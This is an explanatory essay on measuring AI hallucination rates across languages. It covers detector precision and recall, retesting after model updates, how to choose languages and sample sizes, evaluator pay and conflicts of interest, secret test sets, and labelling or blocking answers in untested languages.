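A team can test a hallucination detector by having people check some of the answers it flagged and some it didn't. Suppose it flags 500 of 5,000 answers. People check 100 of the flagged answers and find 60 false, which suggests about 300 errors among the 500. They also check 100 unflagged answers and find 5 false, which suggests the detector missed about 225 errors among the other 4,500. Its estimated precision is 60%, and its estimated recall is 300 out of 525, or 57%.

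The recall estimate is very uncertain because it rests on those five errors. The true share of false answers among the unflagged ones could be from 2% to 11%, so recall could be between about 37% and 76%. Checking only flagged answers would be easier, but it would leave recall unknown.

### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies to one version of a model, so the team should record the version and repeat the test when the developer changes it. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 60 of 300 answers were false before an update, and the new version corrects 20 of them but gets 12 wrong that were previously right. The rate of false answers falls by 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. If each version had been tested on a different sample of 300 questions, the same rates would have a margin of error of 6.2 points.

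Even the smaller margin doesn't show that the model improved. But the team now has a list of 12 new errors it can send to the developer. It can also save time by skipping any answer that is word for word the same as before.

The availability of human evaluators limits how long a team can keep testing new models. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions judged by experts, warns that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organization loses access to those experts. New evaluators would also give somewhat different scores. A team can reduce this problem by having them regrade some of the old answers to see whether they are stricter than the original evaluators.

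The ministry proposes an international set of tests with regular updates and version numbers. If the questions change, the team should keep some of the old ones, or it won't be able to tell whether a lower score means the model got worse or the test got harder.

### Recording when errors appear

Developers should accept error reports in the language of the answer and have them read by someone who understands that language. In the waiting-time formula, this raises the chance that a report is useful, and it doesn't require more users. Machine-translating the reports first could save money, but the translation might lose the mistake the user is describing.

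To measure detection delay, a developer needs to know when the error first appeared and when someone understood the problem. The later date is easy to store with the report. The earlier one is usually missing, but a developer that keeps old versions of its models can ask each one the question several times and use the release date of the earliest version that gives the false answer as a first estimate. This won't work for errors that came from a web search, because the search results may have changed.

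With a dated record of user reports, auditors can also compare languages without leaving errors uncorrected. Suppose they find 40 false answers in German and 40 in Icelandic, and the record includes earlier reports of 12 of the German errors and 1 of the Icelandic ones. Users had then caught 30% of the German errors and 2.5% of the Icelandic ones. An audit mostly finds common errors, so users probably catch a smaller share of rare ones in both languages.

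### Many languages or a few

A team that can check 3,000 answers could check 300 in each of ten languages or 30 in each of 100. If 6 of 30 answers are false, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. That range is too wide to compare languages or track small improvements, but 30 answers are enough to reveal that a model mostly produces nonsense in a particular language.

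The best plan is probably to check 30 answers in each of many languages first, then 300 in the languages where a more precise figure could change a decision. If 25 of the first 30 answers in a language are false, the developer already knows enough to act.

Tests that cover many languages often save money by using machine translation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a test in 61 languages, but experts checked 30,000 items in only 15 of them. For another test, people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated texts. Such tests can give an early warning of problems in many languages, but a low score may reflect a bad translation as much as a bad model.

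A team also has to choose which languages to evaluate. Choosing by number of speakers favours languages such as Saraiki, while choosing by current use favours those in which the model already works well enough to attract users. Choosing the languages whose evaluators are easiest to find could exclude the same languages every time, as in the survey, where South Asian languages dominated the low-resource work. The ministry advises communities to start by realistically assessing their own linguistic, human and financial resources.

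It would help to test a few languages chosen at random from all those in which the model will answer. If a developer tests ten random languages out of 100 and finds severe failures in four, it can reasonably assume that the model has the same problem in many of the other 90. Testing ten languages whose speakers volunteered wouldn't support that conclusion, because those speakers are probably better organized than most.

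### Pay and workload

If two native speakers each check the same 300 answers at five minutes per answer, an audit takes 50 hours of their combined time. Four audits a year would take 200 hours, or $6,000 at a hypothetical rate of $30 an hour. Finding two people with the time and the knowledge may be harder than paying them.

The survey's checklist for researchers includes reporting evaluators' pay and conflicts of interest. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), for example, reports that its graduate students received an hourly rate in line with the local minimum wage. This is low pay for people who have to know a language, check facts in it and explain their decisions in English. Paying by the hour seems better than paying by the answer, which rewards people for accepting whatever looks plausible.

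A team can lose evaluators when the work is demanding, as happened in the 30-language study, and fatigue is a particular risk if one person grades everything. The team should mix the models' answers in random order, because otherwise a reviewer who tires and overlooks more errors would favour whichever model came last. It can also repeat 20 early answers near the end. If the reviewer marked ten of them false the first time but only six the second, the team should recheck the later grades.

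Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small community. Miðeind helped OpenAI train GPT-4 in Icelandic and also built Icelandic tests for its models. There is no sign that this distorted the results, and few others could have done the work. But the results would be easier to trust if a second group also tested the models with its own questions.

### Secret questions and public scrutiny

Hupkes and Bogoychev kept half of their questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents anyone outside the team from finding mistakes in them. The ministry favours open sharing, at least of datasets and methods for measuring bias, and wants developers to work out those methods with the communities concerned.

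A team can keep the current test questions private and let several community members inspect them under an agreement not to copy them. After a year, it publishes the questions and answer key and writes a new set. At 15 minutes per question, replacing 100 questions takes about 25 hours. The team can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file at the start so anyone can later confirm that the questions and answers didn't change.

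This doesn't keep the questions from the company that runs the model, because its servers receive them during the test. Only an agreement not to store or train on them can address that, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether the company kept to it.

### Untested languages

A model will often answer in a language that nobody has tested it in. The developer could block such answers, label them or treat them like any others.

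Blocking is most justified where a failure could hurt someone. Some translations of medical conversations from Dinka and Kanuri were entirely invented, and a doctor who reads only the English might not notice. Jonathan Zimmermann of the Open Knowledge Association takes a similar view of unreviewed AI translations on Wikipedia.

The ministry stresses the benefits of models that work in a local language, including access to public services and help for people with disabilities. Blocking a language would remove these benefits even where the model works fairly well. It would also stop users from finding and reporting errors, and push those who know English to use it instead, though the model's answers about their village may be no more accurate in English. But the ministry says it is not yet clear whether leading models can adequately support every language.

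A specific label is usually the better choice. "Native speakers checked 300 answers in September 2026 and found 14% false" is more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. For an untested language, the label should say that nobody has checked the answers. Many users will probably ignore the label, because whether people check answers depends so much on habit. Those who read it still can't tell from it which answers are false.

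Developers should block an untested language for medical translation and similar uses until native speakers have checked at least a small sample. Checking thirty translations takes about two and a half hours. If a third of the model's translations were invented, the chance of finding none in a sample of thirty would be about one in 190,000.
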